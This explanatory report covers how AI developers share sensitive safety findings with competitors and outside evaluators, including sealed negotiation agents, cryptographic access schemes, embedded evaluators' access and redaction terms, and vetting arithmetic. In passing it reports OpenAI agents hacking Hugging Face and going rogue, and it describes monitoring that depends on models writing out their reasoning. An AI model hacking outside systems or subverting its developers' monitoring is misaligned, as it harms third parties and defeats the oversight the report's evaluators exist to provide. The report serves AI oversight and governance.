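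Stephenson and colleagues model this as a game. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help, while the inventor could make 40 from it alone. Without protection, the investor could take anything the inventor revealed and pay nothing. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and makes 40, and the investor makes 0. In the sealed environment, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. In general, if the inventor can make a fraction α₀ of the full value alone, the inventor's share is (1 + α₀)/2. They prove that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium, or outcome in which neither side could do better by acting differently.

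The proof assumes that the agents faithfully serve their owners and that the invention isn't valuable enough to be worth stealing. To make theft harder, the inventor splits the secret among machines from several suppliers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to read it. If *p* is the chance of detecting each supplier's breach and *C* is the penalty, the secret is safe up to this value:

Φ = *kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ

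With three suppliers and a 50% chance of detecting each breach, an inventor can reveal all of a secret worth up to 21 times the penalty. If the chance is only 10%, the limit falls to about 1.1 times the penalty. An inventor with a more valuable secret should reveal only part of it. The formula assumes that detecting one supplier exposes them all, although an earlier line in the paper uses a different probability.

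The arrangement can still work if the agents make some mistakes. The investor can cap its agent's budget, and the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. In one example, where the most valuable invention is worth 1, the investor expects to profit until the agent's payment errors reach 0.6 with a cap, or 0.4 without one.

A and B could use a similar arrangement. A's agent would bring the whole finding, B's agent would bring B's training records, and the agents would release the test only if both agreed that B needed it. This avoids the problem of the elephant, because B's agent can examine everything before deciding.

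But the theorem covers a sale, and A is not selling anything. The inventor receives a payment that makes up for losing the secret, whereas A gets nothing if B later leaks the finding. The security limit also assumes that thieves weigh their profit against a penalty. That assumption may fit a dishonest supplier, but not a government or a terrorist group that wants to build a deceptive model. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that people periodically break into this kind of hardware.

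The agents must also detect when it is safe to share information. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten AI models that played an inventor's agent in 2,000 simulated conversations. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
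| It was not sealed | 0.30 |
| It was sealed, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It was sealed, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| It was sealed, but a security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check. After a passed check, seven revealed more than they did without evidence, but three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell by about 71%. On average, an unsupported claim that the environment was sealed had a much larger effect than proof.

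This experiment used simulated environments and checks, and some of the models are now old. Even so, A shouldn't leave this decision to its agent. Ordinary software can verify the attestation and give the agent the finding only if the check passes.

### Hiding the access rules

A's conditions for sharing can also reveal its finding. If A announced that it would send a file only to companies that used a particular training step, any reader could guess what the file was about.

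Researchers studied this problem in the early 2000s as part of *automated trust negotiation*, in which two strangers' computers exchange credentials step by step. In *Automated Trust Negotiation*, Winsborough, Seamons and Jones gave each credential its own access rule. For example, B might show the certificate about its two suspect models only to those who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Halvorsen's software would first show only that she works for B. A's software would reply with proof that A had signed, and Halvorsen's could then release the certificate.

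Winsborough and colleagues compared two strategies. An *eager* participant hands over every credential as soon as its rule allows, which is simple but reveals more than necessary. A *parsimonious* participant hands over only what the other side requests. This keeps more credentials private, but the requests can give away sensitive information. For example, if A asks B to prove that it uses a certain training step, the request would reveal that A's finding involves that step.

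*A Unified Scheme for Resource Protection in Automated Trust Negotiation*, by Yu and Winslett, therefore treats access rules as secrets with access rules of their own. Its example is a web page that admits only employees of Microsoft or IBM. Anyone who saw that rule could guess that the two companies were working together. Under the scheme, a visitor can satisfy a rule without seeing it. Halvorsen could send A a signed list of the training steps her team uses, and A's software could check the list against a rule it never showed her. But she would have to list every step because she can't know which one matters, and if she left that one out, A would refuse her even though she qualified.

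*Oblivious envelopes* avoid some of this. *Oblivious Signature-Based Envelope* (Li, Du and Boneh, 2003) describes two people with top-secret clearance who will each show their certificate only to someone who has already proved they have the same clearance. Neither can go first, so they never talk. The paper's solution is an encrypted message that the recipient can open only with a particular signature from a third party. The sender never learns whether the recipient had that signature. In one version, the text of a certificate is the encryption key, and the issuer's signature on that text is the decryption key.

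Suppose an auditor signs a separate statement for each training step that B uses. B then sends A the text of 20 statements, one for each common step, without the signatures and without indicating which statements have been signed. A puts its warning in the envelope for the faulty step and a blank message in each of the other 19. If B uses the faulty step, it can open the warning. If B doesn't, it opens only blanks and learns that the fault is in one of the steps it doesn't use. A doesn't find out which of these happened, so B has revealed nothing about its methods.

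This method is elegant for general warnings but unsuitable for anything more dangerous, because A would not know whether B had read the message and could not limit the number of readers or judge why they needed it. It also relies on exact wording, so the auditor and A must use the same name for each step.

### What leaks when everything works

All of these methods reveal something to one side or the other, even if nobody cheats and the technology doesn't fail.

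| Method | What A learns about B | What B learns about the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Staged disclosure | Whatever B says to reach the next stage | Everything in the stages so far, even if B turns out not to need it |
| Intermediary that reports to A | Whether the finding applies to B | That A asked, if B has to supply information |
| Private set intersection, as in the example | The length of B's list and the number of matches | The length of A's list |
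| Sealed model with a yes or no answer | Whether the finding applies to B, if A sees the answer | Whether it applies to B, if B sees the answer |
| Sealed negotiation | Whether the agents reached a deal | Nothing more without a deal; the agreed material with one |
| Oblivious envelopes | Which statements B asked about | The warning, or that the fault lies elsewhere |

Almost any check also reveals that A has a finding. Stephenson and colleagues point out that merely knowing a finding exists can be valuable. During the Second World War, confirmation that the United States had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. If A suddenly asked five competitors to compare training methods, they could reasonably conclude that it had found something wrong with one of those methods. An employee who heard about the request could pass on that conclusion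 without seeing the finding.

If A runs checks on a fixed schedule, their timing won't reveal that it has found something. A and B could compare lists every Monday, for example, using made-up entries when there was nothing to report. A Monday after A had found a serious fault would then look like any other, and B would learn that A had something only if a check succeeded. This takes very little effort once the software exists, although it would be tedious for a human intermediary.

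A successful check shows that the finding applies to B's models. That is true whether Halvorsen or the strategist submitted the request, so A must still decide whether the requester should receive the finding.

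## How do developers control outsiders who work inside them?

Developer A may decide that Ruth Halvorsen needs its new test, or even its data and settings, but not want to send them to B because it could never be sure of getting every copy back. It could invite her to its office instead. She would read the material on one of A's computers, with one of A's staff in the room, and leave with only the notes A had approved. She would remember the main idea, but probably not thousands of lines of training data.

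AI developers tried this kind of supervised access in 2026, though with outside evaluators rather than competitors' engineers. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. Anthropic compared its scheme to the resident examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The developer still has to decide whom to admit. A certificate can help with that decision, but the developer can rely on it less heavily because the developer also controls what the visitor opens and takes away.

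Supervised access would suit some of A's material better than the rest. Halvorsen could study the data and settings in A's office, but she could hardly run the test there, because B would have to bring its unreleased models to a competitor. The outside evaluator could run the test at B on a locked device, but B's logs might still record every prompt, and the prompts are a large part of the test.

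### Four arrangements

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, took part in four quite different arrangements in 2026.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the unedited reasoning the models write as they work. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all four.

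That summer, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each send one researcher for a three-week pilot. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reproduced and criticised many of the November terms.

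| | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI's summer pilot | Anthropic's October agreement | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | METR | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Six METR staff | Apollo (a team of six), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Best internal models; information on their use and monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, data, records and researchers, depending on the assessment |
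| Devices | Not reported | OpenAI's, which never left the building | Anthropic's | Not reported |
| Exclusions | No clear standard for what companies had to show | Not reported | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Control over publication | Companies could redact their own information but not veto the report | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI may request redactions from Apollo; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

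All four give outsiders more access than the contract OpenAI and Anthropic discussed for testing each other's models, which covered only models already on sale.

### Escorts, categories and tasks

OpenAI's summer pilot comes closest to the visit A might offer Halvorsen. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices. These measures protect well against copying, but they also meant the researchers lost access when they left. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified this.

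Anthropic relies more on categories. It gave the six METR staff laptops, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae, Anthropic's employees may tell them whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Employees can apply that rule in the middle of a conversation because Anthropic has made one decision for the whole role, so they don't have to judge whether METR needs each fact.

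Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review, so an evaluator can earn trust through a record of good work, much as Microsoft's security partners do.

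OpenAI's November agreements tie access to a task. Apollo, for example, has four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. For the first stage, OpenAI will show Apollo selected training data, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour and *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved partway through training). METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it sets its own priorities within that run.

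This is a fairly pure form of need-to-know, and it works less well for an investigator than for an engineer like Halvorsen, who has a known fault to look for. An investigator often can't say in advance which document will matter, so whoever defines the task also limits what the investigator can discover. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

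Mowshowitz called the four assessors good choices and was glad the work was happening, but argued that their access fell well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. The assessors can't see OpenAI's Slack, where employees discuss much of their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

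An earlier investigation showed how much scope can matter. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood into its headquarters. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that the company set the terms, gave the researchers only a few days on site, and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. METR wrote 91 pages about that week. The only account of the full two-month incident was OpenAI's own report, which was 38 pages long and less detailed.

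### How an evaluator protects what it learns

Developers also depend on evaluators to protect information after they leave. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes METR's own need-to-know system, which sorts information into six levels. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They call the developer "playful-panda lab", even when both people in the conversation know who it is.

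METR checks new employees' backgrounds and references, then rehearses awkward questions with them. It warns that denying access to a model can reveal as much as confirming it. If an employee readily says that METR has no access to one company's new model, people will notice when she declines to answer about another's.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic early in 2026. METR gave Anthropic the full 26-page report on the exercise, but gave a redacted version to only some of its own staff (METR, 2026). It published more detailed findings in May.

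These are METR's descriptions of its own practice, though outside experts regularly give it feedback on its security. It has a SOC 2 Type I report, which is weaker evidence than a Type II report because it covers only the design of METR's controls on a particular date.

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March 2026, attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Keeping the material on the developer's own devices avoids much of this risk, because someone who breaks into the evaluator's systems finds less to steal.

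### Who controls what the public learns?

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that both companies had privately sought considerable control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). One person familiar with the talks later said Anthropic had become more open.

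The terms improved during the year. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR did not need the companies' permission to publish, but sent them a draft a week beforehand as a courtesy.

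The companies had other ways to influence that report. Any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving its information for publication, so readers would not have known if one had withdrawn to hide a bad result. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that needing good relationships with the companies affected how it designed the process and made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

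AI developers have control over METR because it depends on them for access. A developer that disliked a report could refuse to admit METR next time, and until the law requires such assessments, the developer also chooses who replaces it. This control does not come from funding, since METR accepts none from AI companies, although it does use a significant amount of free computing credit from them.

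Evaluators can partly protect themselves by securing the right to say what is missing. In OpenAI's summer pilot, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, so readers could not reliably judge how much the redactions mattered. Under the October agreement, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the contents, which gives Anthropic a reason not to stretch the categories.

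Apollo's terms with OpenAI fall somewhere between these. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The terms also treat conversations separately from documents. Apollo cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at weekends. If Apollo finds in the logs that alerts wait until Monday, it can publish that. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

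This is a reasonable protection against gossip and misunderstandings, since an engineer may be wrong about what happens on another team. But it gives OpenAI a good deal of control over undocumented facts that only its employees know. If OpenAI declines to attest to a claim, readers can't tell whether the claim was false or just embarrassing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The longest public record of how redaction works in practice comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. METR's *Updates* page lists five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

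For the earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its report both with and without redactions and asked METR to comment on four points:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the public reasons for removing it
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
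- whether any of the removed material mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR was satisfied with the redactions, which were fairly small and covered topics such as how Anthropic filtered training data and how its models differed from one generation to the next. But METR asked for a summary of some removed information about the models' relative capabilities, because its conclusions relied on that information. Anthropic added some detail to the public version.

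The questions are useful because an outsider who sees only the redacted version cannot answer any of them. However, they apply only to what the author has visibly removed. METR found no specific redactions to comment on when it reviewed the February 2026 report, but that report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had never put in it, such as internal tests of how well models do AI research. A company can therefore reduce redactions by leaving evidence out of the report.

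METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why access to the private version matters. METR had seen a private version of the August 2026 report and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

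### When the trade secret is the evidence

METR published a second document the same day, with redactions that were much harder to accept as routine. Over about 11 weeks, METR had studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

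thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis bears directly on the risk, because the doubling may soon stop if a shortage of computing power is about to slow Anthropic down, but the pace could keep rising if nothing is. A competitor would want the same analysis to work out what to buy or build next.

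Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Publishing the causes is a real information hazard, but withholding them also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider can't tell how much each consideration influenced the company.

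The objection to such secrecy is that the facts developers guard most closely are the ones evaluators most need. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. METR saw the evidence and could report what it concluded, which is far better than nothing, so the objection doesn't show that Anthropic should have published everything. But if METR misread the evidence, nobody outside Anthropic can catch the mistake, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could let a second evaluator examine the same material and publish its own conclusion, which would reduce this problem without giving anything to competitors.

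Excluding material from an assessment is more serious than redacting it, because the evaluator never sees it. Anthropic's October agreement excludes model architecture, which the company considers especially likely to leak. A model's architecture is its internal design, and it can affect whether anyone can monitor the model. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. A model designed to do more of its reasoning internally might be more capable but would leave less to read. An evaluator who couldn't ask about the design might judge the monitoring adequate for today's models and miss that it won't work on the next one.

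METR's 2025 review suggests a partial remedy. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment relied on and asked the company to confirm them. An evaluator could similarly ask whether the next model will do much more of its reasoning without writing it down. The answer would reveal far less than a diagram of the architecture. But the evaluator would have to take the company's word for it, unless someone she trusted, such as an independent verification organisation, could inspect the design to confirm it.

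### Evaluators who work for rivals

Developers also worry that an evaluator will carry secrets to a competitor. Reuters reported in October that the companies and evaluators were discussing two precautions: developers' staff would observe embedded teams at work, and nobody embedded at one laboratory could work at another at the same time.

Observers would make copying harder, but they might also make employees less willing to speak. An engineer who would mention unread alerts over lunch probably won't if a colleague from security is at the table. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. A developer could have observers watch the evaluators handle documents but leave the room during interviews.

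The ban on working for two laboratories at once resembles the rules for clean teams in mergers. Its effect depends heavily on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban covering organisations would force it to leave one of them, and few other groups have the expertise to replace it. A ban covering individuals is more practical, because METR already separates its projects and could assign different staff to each company.

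Even if individuals were banned from working for two developers at once, an evaluator could finish at developer A on Friday and start at developer B on Monday, still knowing what she learned at A. A waiting period would help, because details of a training method lose value as methods change. But six months is a long time for a specialist to go without similar work, and someone would have to pay her during it.

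The limit also has a drawback for safety. The Frontier Risk Report could assess the whole industry because one organisation had seen inside four companies. If the outside evaluator discovers A's fault while working at A, she is best able to recognise it at B. Under a strict ban she could not work there, and her confidentiality agreement would stop her from telling a colleague who did. A could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance that its evaluators may use general lessons elsewhere, such as that ordinary tests can miss hidden misbehaviour, while keeping its data and settings secret.

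### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees who talk to evaluators also need to know the rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. A week later, OpenAI fired all three. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times, gives both sides' accounts.

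OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside researcher. The investigation followed a 1 September report in The Information that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, as the suspected source. OpenAI told the Journal that the three had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

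The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. The researchers also say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had supposedly mishandled. They had been urging developers to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. They fear OpenAI will use the case to restrict outside oversight.

Two of the three had some permission to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni said OpenAI authorised him to discuss a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, and he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, for which METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor. Korbak said he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak was told that he had dealt with a third party "through unsanctioned channels".

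Some of the chats used disappearing messages. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited this as a reason for firing them. The company said it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Deleting messages does protect them from someone who steals a phone, but it also removes evidence that an investigator could use to prove a leak or clear someone of one.

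Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. If her account is right, OpenAI left her for months with access she did not need, even after she pointed it out. Jack Teixeira similarly had access to intelligence that his job did not require.

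The public evidence shows that permission to talk to an outsider can leave a lot unsettled, though it doesn't establish whether anyone leaked secrets. OpenAI had approved an outside contact for each researcher, along with a subject for Balesni and a project for Korbak, but the company and the researchers later disagreed about the channel and what had been shared through it. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties at all, and he wants developers to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. That fear matters for embedded evaluation because even an evaluator with a company laptop learns much of what she knows from the people around her.

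If A invites Halvorsen to its office, it should therefore write rules for its own engineer as well as for her. The engineer needs to know which parts of the finding she may discuss, which messaging system to use afterwards, how long that system keeps messages, and whom to ask when Halvorsen raises something the rules don't cover. A should also provide an encrypted system that keeps a record, so that both of them can protect their messages from theft and still show later what the messages contained.

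## What does a valid certificate prove, and when is it enough to share?

If A checks Ruth Halvorsen's certificate and finds nothing wrong, A can be confident that B signed these statements about whoever holds Halvorsen's key and had not withdrawn them when A checked. To decide whether to send her the new test, A also has to estimate how likely she is to leak it, how much harm a leak would do, and what she could achieve with the test.

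### Proof and evidence

An "extended validation" certificate identifies the company that controls a website. Before signing one, the issuer must investigate the company's legal identity under rules that issuers and browser makers have agreed, and it promises only that it followed those rules when it checked. CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, which contains the rules, states that these certificates cover a company's identity, not its behaviour. They offer no assurance that the company is honest, obeys the law, is safe to deal with or is even still doing business.

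Halvorsen's certificate covers much more than her identity, but some of its entries give A far better grounds for confidence than others.

| What A wants to know | What the certificate gives A |
|---|---|
| Did B make these statements? | Proof, unless someone has stolen B's key |
| Does the applicant control Halvorsen's key? | Proof |
| Had B withdrawn the certificate? | Proof that B had not published a withdrawal when A checked |
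| Is Halvorsen honest? | Some evidence, because she passed checks in February 2025 |
| Is she competent to run the test? | Some evidence, from her role |
| Does she need the test today? | Some evidence, because her manager described her task on 7 December |
| Will she keep to the permitted use? | Her promise |
| Will she show the test to a colleague? | Her promise |
| Is her computer free of malicious software? | Almost nothing, because the audit ended in September |

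The entry on vetting provides less assurance than it appears to. According to *AI Security Priorities*, ordinary commercial background checks cannot identify people who are vulnerable to blackmail or have worrying contacts with a foreign intelligence service. The agenda recommends repeating checks periodically and whenever someone's access to sensitive information changes significantly. Halvorsen's checks are 21 months old, so A could reasonably ask for new ones before sharing anything more dangerous than the test.

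### The wrong person with the right login

An applicant can prove that they control a key without proving who they are. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, lets approved researchers study the data with names removed. In April 2026, it found some of this data for sale on a Chinese online marketplace. The Next Web described the incident as a contract violation by trusted researchers.

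UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), which followed in June, describes two of the three cases differently. At one Chinese hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login. At another, a temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account. The hospitals had approval and the accounts were genuine, so a check of either would have passed. UK Biobank cautions that it had to rely heavily on what the institutions told it and had little opportunity to verify this independently.

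An honest recipient's computer can also leak. In October 2026, attackers broke into the system that publishes new versions of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer et al., 2026) reports that the attackers released a version containing malware that stole credentials and loaded tools that let them run their own code. Halvorsen's hardware key would stop such malware from copying her private key. But if her computer had installed that version, the malware might have copied A's test as soon as she opened it.

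### How much does vetting reduce the risk?

Vetting can still help a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a finding and 10 of them would leak it. If vetting passes 95% of the honest applicants and 20% of the dishonest ones, it cuts the number of would-be leakers who receive the finding from 10 to 2.

| | Honest | Would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 990 | 10 |
| Accepted | About 940 | 2 |
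| Refused | About 50 | 8 |

Two of the roughly 942 people accepted would leak, so the risk per person has fallen from 1% to about 0.21%. In general, if a fraction *q* of applicants would leak, and vetting passes a fraction *h* of honest applicants and *d* of dishonest ones, the risk per accepted person is:

*r* = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*h*)

If A shares the finding with 20 people who each leak independently with probability *r*, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − *r*)²⁰. This is about 18% without vetting and about 4% with it.

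These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many dishonest people pass vetting. If half of them passed, the chance of at least one leaker among 20 would be about 10%. A pass rate that high is quite possible, since background checks mostly look for past misconduct and many leakers have none on record.

The calculation also leaves out carelessness. According to The Next Web, an investigation before the sale listings appeared found that UK Biobank data had leaked dozens of times through GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Researchers probably caused many of those leaks by accident when posting their work. Checks on honesty do little to prevent accidental leaks, so A also needs evidence of how recipients store and handle files.

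### When recipients share a weakness

The 4% figure assumes that each person's vetting succeeds or fails independently. If one issuer vetted all 20 people, a failure by that issuer could affect all of them.

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, of faking much of the process. DeepDelver's *Delve* alleged that the company fabricated evidence of tests and board meetings and used auditors who signed whatever they received. Delve's founders denied this. According to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, they blamed a malicious customer who they said had stolen company data, but conceded that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. They offered every customer a new audit. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with the company.

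If the allegations are true, a sender that trusted Delve's customers may have legal as well as security problems. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certificates may fall on the companies that relied on them. Even if the allegations are false, a cautious sender would have had to recheck every certificate obtained through Delve, including those of companies with excellent security.

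Suppose there is a 5% chance that A's issuer has been passing everyone. If it has, the 20 recipients would be no safer than unvetted applicants, and the chance that at least one of them leaks would return to 18%. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk rises only from about 4% to 5%. The risk is greater if dishonest people learn which issuer is careless and apply through it. If 10% of that issuer's applicants would leak, the chance of at least one leaker among 20 is 88%, and the average rises to about 8%, double the original 4%.

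A second certificate helps only if it comes from a separate investigation. A second, independent check as good as the first would cut the risk per person from 0.21% to about 0.04%. But the whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for both SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, so a sender that demanded both from a Delve customer might have mistaken one check for two.

A shared legal duty breaks the assumption differently, because vetting recipients does not reduce the risk. Suppose five of the 20 recipients work in a country whose government can require them to hand over security findings. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the government will demand this finding and use it for an attack, and that all five would obey. The chance of a leak from any source is then about 14%, however honest the five are.

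Removing four of these five would hardly reduce the risk, because the government could still get the finding from the fifth. A would have to remove all five to eliminate that risk. Once A has accepted the risk from one of them, including the other four adds little. If A treated the five as independent, it would miss this, because the formula would put the risk from them alone at 41%. The same applies to the risk of a break-in when several readers at B share a computer network.

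### A rule for deciding

A should share a finding with a recipient when:

expected benefit of this recipient's acting on it > added leak risk × harm from a leak

The benefit should include only what this recipient would add. If Halvorsen already has the test, a second engineer on her team may add little, although he is as likely to leak it as she is. Similarly, the added risk is small if many people already have the finding or if attackers are likely to discover it soon anyway.

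Estimating the harm is harder, partly because a reader may infer more than the sender reveals. *Reasoning about the Impacts of Information Sharing* (2013) describes a case in which British intelligence wants to tell two spies that a European country will invade France, without revealing that the country is Germany. The sender has to estimate how likely each spy is to work out the rest. A similarly has to estimate what someone could work out from its test. Suppose a leaked test would do $10 million of harm directly, and there is a 1% chance that someone could use it to work out the data and settings, whose release would do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm from leaking the test is $20 million.

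The table below uses invented figures to apply the rule to the three people who asked A for details. It assumes there is a 30% chance that B's models have the fault and that catching it before release would prevent $50 million of harm, so the test is worth $15 million if Halvorsen has it. The outside evaluator could run the test for two other developers in the same position, but her work with several clients makes a leak more likely.

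| Request | Expected benefit | Added leak risk | Harm from a leak | Risk × harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen: test | $15 million | 0.21% | $20 million | $42,000 | Share |
| Halvorsen: data and settings, before she runs the test | $200,000 | 0.21% | $1 billion | $2.1 million | Withhold |
| Halvorsen: data and settings, after the test finds the fault | $10 million | 0.21% | $1 billion | $2.1 million | Share |
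| Strategist: test | None | 0.21% | $20 million | $42,000 | Withhold |
| Evaluator: test | $30 million | 1% | $20 million | $200,000 | Share |
| Evaluator: data and settings | $500,000 | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | Withhold |

In this example, the strategist is as trustworthy as Halvorsen, but A refuses to give the strategist the test because he would do nothing useful with it. The evaluator is five times as likely as Halvorsen to leak, but A should still give her the test because she would do so much good with it.

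The decision on the data and settings changes once the test finds the fault, so A should then ask for a new statement of Halvorsen's task instead of relying on the original certificate.

A can also calculate how wrong its estimates would have to be to change a decision. Sharing the test with Halvorsen is worthwhile unless the chance that she leaks it is above 75%, so a valid certificate is easily enough, and A could share the test even without vetting her. For the data and settings, the limit is 1%, the same as the assumed risk from an unvetted applicant, so vetting makes a real difference. If a leak would do $10 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, the limit falls to 0.1%, and Halvorsen is too risky even after vetting. A should then show her the material only under supervision in its own office, if at all.

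If a finding could help someone kill a large number of people, nobody can estimate the harm to within a factor of ten, so A should not rely on a calculation to justify sharing it. A could decide beforehand that some material never leaves its premises, whatever the estimated benefit.

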